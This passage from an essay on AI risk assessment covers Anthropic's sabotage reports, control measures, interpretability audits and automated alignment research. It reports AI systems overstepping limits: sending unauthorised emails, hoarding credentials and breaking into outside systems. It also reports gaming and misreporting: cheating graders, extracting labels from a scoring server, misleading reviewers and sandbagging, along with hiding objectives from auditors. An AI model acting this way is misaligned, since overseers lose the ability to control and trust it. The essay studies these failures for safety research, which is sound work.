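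METR still thought serious hidden misalignment was unlikely, partly because of Opus 4's limited abilities. But it interviewed only one employee to test Anthropic's answers for consistency, and it could not directly verify the company's estimates of effective compute.

### The 2026 reports

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, arranges the argument differently. It starts with expectations based on earlier models and the training process, adds the results of an alignment assessment, and then argues that the model could not have undermined that assessment. According to NDTV, the report also describes Opus 4.6 misbehaving during internal use by sending unauthorised emails to complete tasks and aggressively acquiring authentication tokens, which work like digital keys to other systems.

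METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, and METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was again about evaluation awareness, which might have made the assessment less sensitive than it appeared. The assessment had also missed some mild misbehaviour, suggesting that it might have missed more. METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

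A company decides whether to let a new model do research before the model has any public record, so that last piece of evidence comes too late to inform the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before broader internal use of agents running on its next major model. But the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. A one-day review is better than none, but it can't reproduce a project that lasts weeks.

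Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August is far more formal. It concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and it divides misalignment by whether Anthropic already knows about it and whether it appears in most situations or only in particular ones. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside commentary, sets out the resulting judgements:

| Misalignment | Anthropic's judgement of its likelihood or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
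|---|---|---|
| Known from observed behaviour | Exists, but expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Low expected harm | Likely |

In each case, the risk is roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause if nothing stopped it and by the chance that safeguards fail. Almost all of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. If they lack this ability, not having found a plot is good evidence that there isn't one.

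Some invented numbers show why this claim matters so much. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of severe misalignment in most situations, a 50 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe if nothing intervened, and a 40 per cent chance that safeguards fail. Multiplied together, these give a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe. Now suppose the model is better at concealment than anyone thought. Clean test results are then weaker evidence of alignment, and monitoring catches less, so the chance of misalignment might rise to 10 per cent and the chance of safeguards failing to 80 per cent. The result is 4 per cent, twenty times the original estimate. The factors are not independent, because a single wrong assumption can make two of them too low at once.

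Anthropic acknowledges this in its list of limitations, which includes the possibilities that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, change suddenly as they grow, and are more aware of being evaluated than it has detected. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes but can't count for much as evidence of whether Claude is trustworthy.

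The outside commentary welcomes the attempt to formalise the risks but calls many of the arguments hand-wavy. For example, Anthropic's argument that its eight remaining pathways are sufficient amounts to saying that it tried hard to think of others. The criticism seems fair, though any safety case for a new technology will have the same gap. Writing the judgements down at least shows which ones need better evidence.

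Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The increase suggests that Anthropic does not use these reports only to reassure people.

### The controls that the case depends on

Evidence about a model's aims will probably remain incomplete for some time, so the case also needs limits on what a misaligned model could do. It relies on these controls:

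- Secure model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a company can't monitor or switch off a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.
- Limited permissions, so that an agent gets only the data, tools and network access its task requires.
- Human approval of consequential steps, such as launching a large training run or changing a successor's training data.
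- Records complete enough for people to reconstruct what an agent did.
- Independent review by people who can see the evidence and have no stake in the answer.
- The ability to stop a model and reverse what it has done.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 without OpenAI's knowledge, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This incident is evidence that AI companies do not yet reliably meet these conditions.

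Anthropic has had its own failures with permissions and records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident only while gathering material for METR. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity.

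Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. None of these causes requires the hidden long-term aims in Cotra's argument. A model too focused on finishing its task can be dangerous if its permissions are wider than anyone realises, so companies need to test those limits instead of assuming they work.

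Human approval has become harder to rely on since the pilot. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that no critical part of its research commonly ran on Claude without frequent human participation and review. It therefore estimated that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time an experiment took, but it expected this protection to weaken. Claude now writes most of the company's code. People can still approve the important steps, but METR's point about research direction means that these include choosing which questions to study as well as which commands to run.

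Independent review has improved in some ways. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, a considerable change from earlier arrangements. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

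Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few staff and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

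METR's discovery about the chain of thought shows that a reviewer with close ties can still find important errors. It doesn't answer the objection about authority, because Anthropic's own leaders hold the power to withdraw a model that a reviewer finds unsafe.

The pilot report assumes that a handful of clear sabotage attempts would be enough for Anthropic to remove a model from important work, modify it or watch it much more closely. That is plausible when the model is one tool among many. These steps become much harder to take when thousands of agents run on the same model and most current projects depend on them. They also can't undo some kinds of damage, such as the theft of a copy of the weights.

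Requiring fresh permission to continue can make it easier to stop a model. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends staged deployment and recurrent authorisation, so that a model's access grows gradually and people have to renew it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* similarly favours periodic assessments of a whole company over assessments of a single model at its public release. Regular reviews would require a company to justify keeping a model at work as its abilities, permissions and record changed. An unconvinced reviewer could recommend letting the permission lapse without waiting for proof of sabotage.

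## Auditing a model by examining its internals

A reviewer deciding whether a model may go on doing research would want answers to four questions:

- What is the model aiming at?
- Does it know when someone is testing it?
- Is it doing its best, or holding back?
- When training seemed to remove a fault, did it remove the fault or hide it?

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, could in principle help with all four.

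### What behaviour leaves open

Two models can behave identically for different reasons. One might report its failed experiments because it is honest, and the other because it expects someone to check. They will behave differently only when the second model expects nobody to check, which is when developers are least likely to see the difference.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares asking a model whether it is dangerous to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the ability or may be hiding it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes models that deliberately do badly on such tests or act more cooperatively than they otherwise would.

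To test research behaviour directly, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). In a later round, it found no unprompted sabotage by any model. When it tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. These results are reassuring about Opus 4.7 only if it would have acted the same way in a real company, and the institute warns that models are becoming more aware that they are being evaluated.

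Cotra's argument also implies that it is hard to tell whether a repair to a model has worked, because a model that has learned only to avoid getting caught will pass the next test too.

### Tools for looking inside

A language model represents each word fragment it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, which successive layers of the network revise. Developers can record all of these activations, but people can't tell what the raw numbers mean by reading them.

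The simplest tool is a probe. To detect whether a model is reading French, researchers collect its activations, a list of numbers *h*, on French and English passages. They find weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w* · *h* + *b* is positive for French and negative for English. Applying the probe to new text takes very little compute. A probe for deception uses honest and deceptive answers instead, but good examples are hard to find. If all the deceptive answers come from role-play, the probe may only detect role-play. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he finds boring but effective.

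A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead builds a dictionary of concepts from the activations themselves. It approximates each list of activations as a sum:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a feature, a pattern of activations that ideally corresponds to one concept, and each *a* is that feature's strength. Training makes the sum match *h* as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers, or another AI model, then read the passages where a feature is strongest and label it. One feature that Anthropic found represents genres of music that express discontent. Amodei reports that the company found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. An auditor who finds no feature for deception therefore can't conclude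 that the model has no such concept.

Circuit tracing tracks how a model's features influence one another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". The trace shows the model worked out the answer in two steps rather than memorising it.

Steering means changing a model's activations and observing what happens. Anthropic once amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also use steering to test an interpretation, because if a feature controls a behaviour, changing the feature should change that behaviour.

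A newer method describes a model's activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores well if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In one test, the descriptions suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, edited related words too, and converted the edit into a change in the activations. The model then produced the new rhyme about half the time, which is decent evidence that the description had captured something the model was using. But the descriptions also contain many false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere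 in the text, so the team trusts recurring themes more than single claims.

### The audit of a planted objective

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden aim that its researchers had planted in a version of Claude. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the AI models that score a chatbot's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

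The researchers left the other five biases out of the second stage as a check. A model would exploit those five if it had learned to please reward models, but not if it had only picked up 47 habits. In a later replication, another model did exploit the biases held back from this training.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes the audit that followed. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model through the company's API and failed despite extensive efforts.

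The successful methods included sparse autoencoders, which revealed features that became active when the model pursued its objective, even in response to innocent questions. Another method needed no access to internals. The researchers had trained the model to hide its objective when writing as an assistant, but not when writing the user's next message, and those messages sometimes revealed it. This happened in only about 1 per cent of samples, so an auditor would need many attempts. Searching the training data also helped a great deal, because it contained the documents about the fictional study.

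Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports their results, which appear here with those of the human teams:

| Investigators | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three human teams | Weights and a sample of the training data | All found the objective |
| One human team | Conversation only | Did not find it |
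| A single AI agent | Conversation, internal tools and data search | Found it in 13% of attempts |
| Many AI agents with pooled findings | The same | Found it in 42% of attempts |

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, and that success in auditing depended mainly on interpretability tools and data search.

The human result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it first appears. The successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The sparse autoencoder had also learned its features partly from the invented documents, and agents that later used one not trained on those documents failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the tool may have worked as a complicated way of searching the training data. If a model developed a bad aim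 by accident, its training data would probably not include a study describing that aim.

Two follow-ups address this objection. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained the same objective into Meta's Llama 3.3. At first the model often disclosed the objective when questioned. After further training to resist such questioning, it almost never did, and asking it to write the user's turn no longer revealed the objective either, but it exploited the biases as often as before. Anyone who relied on the model's answers about itself would have wrongly concluded that the further training had fixed the problem.

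One internal feature still became active when this model exploited a bias, even though the sparse autoencoder came from the ordinary version of Llama and wasn't trained on the invented documents. Such evidence could show whether a fault has been removed or only hidden. But the feature also responds to chemistry in ordinary use, and the researchers don't know whether an auditor would have understood its significance.

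Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents natural-language descriptions of a model's activations, but no training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions, and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in this test. Descriptions from a later layer of the network did not mention reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer would have missed the main finding.

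### Many planted faults instead of one

Success with one famous model may not carry over to others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or passing off rigged code as a complete solution. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

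| What the auditing agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that wrote varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that got the target to write as the user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools in *AuditBench* worked from outside the model. Internal tools raised the auditing agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained most strongly to hide their behaviour. Steering towards honesty did the most harm, because the models often produced false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating.

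The agents sometimes had good evidence but did not use it. Some models had learned to write code that produced the expected answers to particular tests without solving the problem. Their features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Other agents did much better with a model that was biased against AI regulation. Features about government and regulation raised their success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, though the best outside methods succeeded in 15.

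The results may understate what experts could do, since the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. They may also overstate how easy it is to find faults that nobody trained in deliberately. Training a model for one narrow behaviour tends to leave a small, readable trace in the activations, while a fault that emerged gradually could be more diffuse. Methods that don't examine a model's internals look weaker for detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. *AuditBench* cites an earlier exercise in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

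### Internal evidence before release

By 2026 Anthropic regularly used internal evidence in its assessments, unlike in its 2025 audit of Opus 4. The clearest practical benefit was in tracing a mundane bug. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model fixating, well before it answered, on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led Anthropic to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

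Another case is closer to research work. Testers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Circuit tracing indicated that the model had already worked out 491 itself and relied on that more than on the tool. The descriptions referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it noticed the conflict and had not planned to deceive. The answer was right, but a research assistant that silently replaces a measurement with its own expectation could ruin an experiment.

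The most important use has been measuring evaluation awareness. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 through 16 evaluations, sampled 50 points in each response, and checked whether the description of any point showed that the model suspected a test. On ten evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses showed such signs, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned the suspicion in writing. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside the company, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

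In one test, the model had information that an engineer about to shut it down was having an affair. It did not blackmail him. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". This makes the result weaker evidence of how the model would behave in a real case, although it might well have behaved the same way.

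Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the team checked whether the measurement moved in the right direction. The measurement rose when they steered the model towards recognising a test, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they rewrote the questions to look more realistic. However, it is not an accurate count. On the blackmail test, it showed less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, partly because 50 points are a small sample of a very long response.

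Once researchers can find a model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, they can suppress it and run the test again. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, a model it assessed in April 2026. If bad behaviour increases when the model no longer seems to suspect a test, the original result was too favourable. If behaviour stays the same, the result is more trustworthy, but not conclusive, because the suppression may be incomplete or disturb something else.

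Anthropic also examined models during training. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the company's report on Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that checked sampled transcripts for features linked to deception, cheating and evaluation awareness. In one training task, the instructions forbade macros, which are small stored routines. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. According to descriptions of its activations, that line was a way to mislead the grader.

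In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its internals indicated that it was aware of breaking a rule as it did so. Ignorance of the rules is therefore a poor explanation, and more training on them is unlikely to be enough. Digital Applied (2026) adds that in coding exercises where the risk of cheating the grader was high, the model showed a hidden awareness of being graded in about 24 per cent of training episodes and exploited it in 6 per cent.

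Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated auditor examined five models, identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and cleared the two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal their actions, so the test doesn't resolve METR's earlier doubt about faults that are rare or well hidden.

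Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic examining its own models. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to internals as well, because without it they may soon be unable to verify a company's claims about loss of control. This seems right, since an evaluator who sees only good behaviour can't tell whether the model suspected it was being tested, and would have to take the company's word for it.

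### Amodei's target and its critics

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his case for interpretability in April 2025. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and considered it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI, which developers would use to find problems in a model, then use again after further training to check whether the problems were fixed. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

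He presented this as a condition for deploying very powerful AI responsibly, but he didn't want governments to require it yet because the science was too immature for a law to specify what companies should do. He favoured requiring companies to disclose their safety practices instead. His own forecast was slower than the company's target. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan of very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035.

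*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that current approaches, including interpretability, will not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems. Nanda had once held the view he was criticising. He later added a correction because the claim he had set out to refute, that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, was stronger than what Amodei wrote.

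The main difficulty is showing that a model is not deceptive. Finding a deceptive circuit would be strong evidence of deception, but, as Nanda points out in a post, failing to find one could mean that the auditor missed it. One reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could avoid this problem by running only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of a model that they cover. The newer natural-language descriptions capture 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations at one layer, which is better but still leaves plenty of room for an auditor to miss something.

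Another reader proposed a lower standard, under which developers might need to know only roughly how common deception is and whether it is rising or falling from one model to the next. This would be much easier to measure, and it might be enough for a research assistant with narrow permissions and human reviewers. It would be much less reassuring for thousands of agents with access to a successor model's training, where a single deceptive act could matter.

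Nanda has since favoured more modest goals. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda said his team now chooses tasks where it can measure whether a method helps with a concrete safety problem. His example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. He still thinks interpretability is worth funding as one layer of defence among several.

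As of December 2026, the published evidence falls well short of Anthropic's target. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious hidden fault, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58 per cent of faults, the best rate in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about 4.5 per cent. If it finds 22 per cent, roughly the average for the hardest models, the chance falls only to 8 per cent. An audit that found 99 per cent of faults would lower it to about 0.1 per cent. These figures only illustrate how much the detection rate matters, because natural faults may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

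One of Anthropic's auditing agents found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, which the company could cite as evidence that auditors already find most problems. But the agent worked by holding hundreds of conversations, and a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts. The target was for interpretability to find problems reliably. Anthropic says it has already met its threshold for accelerating AI research, so the research systems are arriving before the scan that Amodei hoped would check them.

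### Reading the chain of thought

Developers also read a model's chain of thought because it is much easier to understand than activations. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) explains why the company made this its main bet. He published the essay on the day OpenAI announced its automated research intern. Reasoning models get much of their ability from working through problems in writing. If developers reward or penalize only the final result, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad aim in its reasoning.

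OpenAI therefore tries not to train the reasoning itself. When it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to protect the reasoning from later pressure to look acceptable. Anthropic's mistaken statement to METR about the training of Opus 4 shows how easily a company can lose track of such pressure.

Written reasoning appears to be very useful to auditors. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases on clinical questions. Agents auditing these models from outside succeeded much more often when a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). However, a chain of thought can't reveal aims that a model pursues without writing about them, and when Opus 4.6 was aware of being evaluated, it often didn't write that down.

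Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method is "progressively diminishing", partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning untouched. Newer models can also do much more without writing out any reasoning. He hopes further research can reverse some of the loss, perhaps by training monitors that read both the reasoning and the activations. He expects general AI progress to depend increasingly on whether developers trust their monitoring.

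UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports similar concerns, based on interviews with 25 experts from companies, governments, non-profits and universities. It concludes that oversight works fairly well on today's systems but depends on properties that future systems may lack, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for this. The experts disagreed about whether developers will switch to models that reason entirely in their activations. If developers do, auditors will lose one of their best sources of evidence and depend much more on the tools that did poorly in *AuditBench*.

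Pachocki, a senior figure at an AI company, believes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards. His essay gives no figures for how far monitoring has weakened, so outsiders can't judge how urgent the problem is. But he has seen the internal evaluations, and his conclusion is inconvenient for a company that sells more capable models.

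He also sees arguments for training much smarter models quickly. The strongest is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems before attackers break in. OpenAI still directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he thinks that is the only way to remain at the frontier. He wants the company to build an automated researcher and work with it on alignment, which would mean relying on a system whose reasoning people may find harder to read than that of earlier models.

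## Two ways of using AI for safety research: automated alignment researchers and Bengio's Scientist AI

Pachocki plans to build an automated researcher and then work with it on alignment, which creates a dilemma. Ideally, people would understand a model's aims before letting it do research unsupervised. But the methods for doing this are immature and models are improving quickly, so developers may need automated researchers to finish the methods in time.

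Researchers at Anthropic have given AI agents safety problems with measurable answers, so that people can grade the work without having to trust the agents. Bengio instead wants to build an AI that has no goals, so that people don't have to worry about harmful ones.

### A safety problem with a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise models much smarter than themselves.

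The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. A small model, the teacher, labelled the training examples, sometimes wrongly. The agents looked for ways to train a larger model, the student, on these labels so that it ended up better than its teacher. They received a score for each method:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

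Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student would reach 80 per cent with correct labels. If the student reaches 75 per cent using the teacher's labels, the method scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools, and they shared findings and code. Agents without these suggestions soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress.

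The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the human researchers adapted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring effectively turned the test questions into practice questions, so 0.97 probably overstates how good the methods are.

Results on other tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 when the student judged mathematical answers and 0.47 when it judged code, still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

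Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The company's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example and relies more on the student's initial predictions where the teacher is unreliable. Sonnet 4's initial predictions, at least as the team measured them, were too weak for this to help. The test therefore shows that a good score on small models may not carry over, but leaves open how the best method would have done.

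The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see if it worked. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction and checking whether the score went up. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. But some of the shortcuts also worked on test questions from a different source, so even a good score on unfamiliar data didn't prove that a method was sound.

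### Ten measurable faults

A larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and falling for jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents proposed training methods and tested them on several benchmarks at once. Each attempt got about half an hour on one chip. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method did not count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

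For all ten faults, the top method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The variety of tests seems to have mattered, because the agents' improvements didn't generalise when they optimised for a single benchmark.

The team also paid 28 researchers with AI safety experience to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving each up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every fault, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The fairer conclusion is that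 agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour the team paid people.

Another part of the study comes closer to a model aligning its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released model with its full alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples.

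However, Sonnet 5 was working towards a high score on that same audit, while Anthropic's full training must address many other problems. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't apply directly to overall alignment. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a company would need to know before relying on such methods.

Cheating was rarer than the earlier experiment might suggest. The team's monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent, and none of these produced a method that the team reported. Most involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. The monitor's final judgements came from Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, so the monitor may have missed cheating that the model doesn't recognise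 as cheating. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

### Questions nobody can grade

A developer can use a benchmark to check whether a model lies less often in a set of known situations. But no benchmark can measure whether the model would lie in an untested situation where lying would matter much more, and the developer would need to know that before giving the model control of a research programme.

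Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call such questions "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). These tasks have no clear criterion for success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. The paper gives the example of deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more advanced one. Capabilities researchers face fewer of these questions because they can usually measure what they are trying to improve.

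Their argument holds even if agents don't sabotage anything. As in Cotra's argument, training on human approval favours work that looks right, so even an honest agent's remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test to the model being tested.

Combining the evidence is difficult even if every study is correct. Suppose the next model has a 10 per cent chance of scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden aim, and each of ten studies has an even chance of missing this. If the studies are independent and none finds a problem, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 9,000. But if they all rely on the same assumption, so that they either all catch the scheming or all miss it, the chance falls only to about 1 in 19. Agents with the same weights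 and training are especially likely to produce studies that share assumptions, and they may produce too many studies for people to trace which assumptions they share.

Other sciences often recover from bad judgement through further experiments. Physicists, for example, gave up the idea that light travels through a substance called the ether after experiments failed to detect it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this correction, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

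Anthropic reasonably hopes that success on gradable problems will eventually help with the others, which is why the team chose to study how weak teachers can train strong students. If agents discover a general way to do this, developers could use it to train agents to judge research that people find hard to grade. But to check whether the training had worked, someone would need to recognise good judgement on questions that people can't grade.

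One response is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. For example, two models might debate a claim until they have narrowed their disagreement to one point that a person can check. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but some of the smaller points will still need difficult judgements. Existing methods also don't provide a way to combine the answers when their errors are related.

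### The circularity objection

Critics of automated alignment research can object more generally that people have no more reason to trust a tool than the model that built it. People want better tools because they don't understand what AI models are aiming at, and they would be relying on one of those models to build the tools. A misaligned model could, for example, build a lie detector that catches every other model's lies but misses its own.

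The best reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Someone who doesn't know a padlock's combination may need hours to find it, but can test one in seconds, no matter who suggested it. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with those methods themselves.

This reply works well for many tools. If an agent invents a new method for finding hidden objectives, people can plant objectives in other models and see whether the method finds them. *AuditBench* tested existing tools this way. People don't have to trust the agent or know how it got the idea, but they must choose the test themselves and decide whether planted objectives resemble the ones that arise by accident. Checking also takes time, and the verification gap could widen if agents produce tools faster than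 people can test them.

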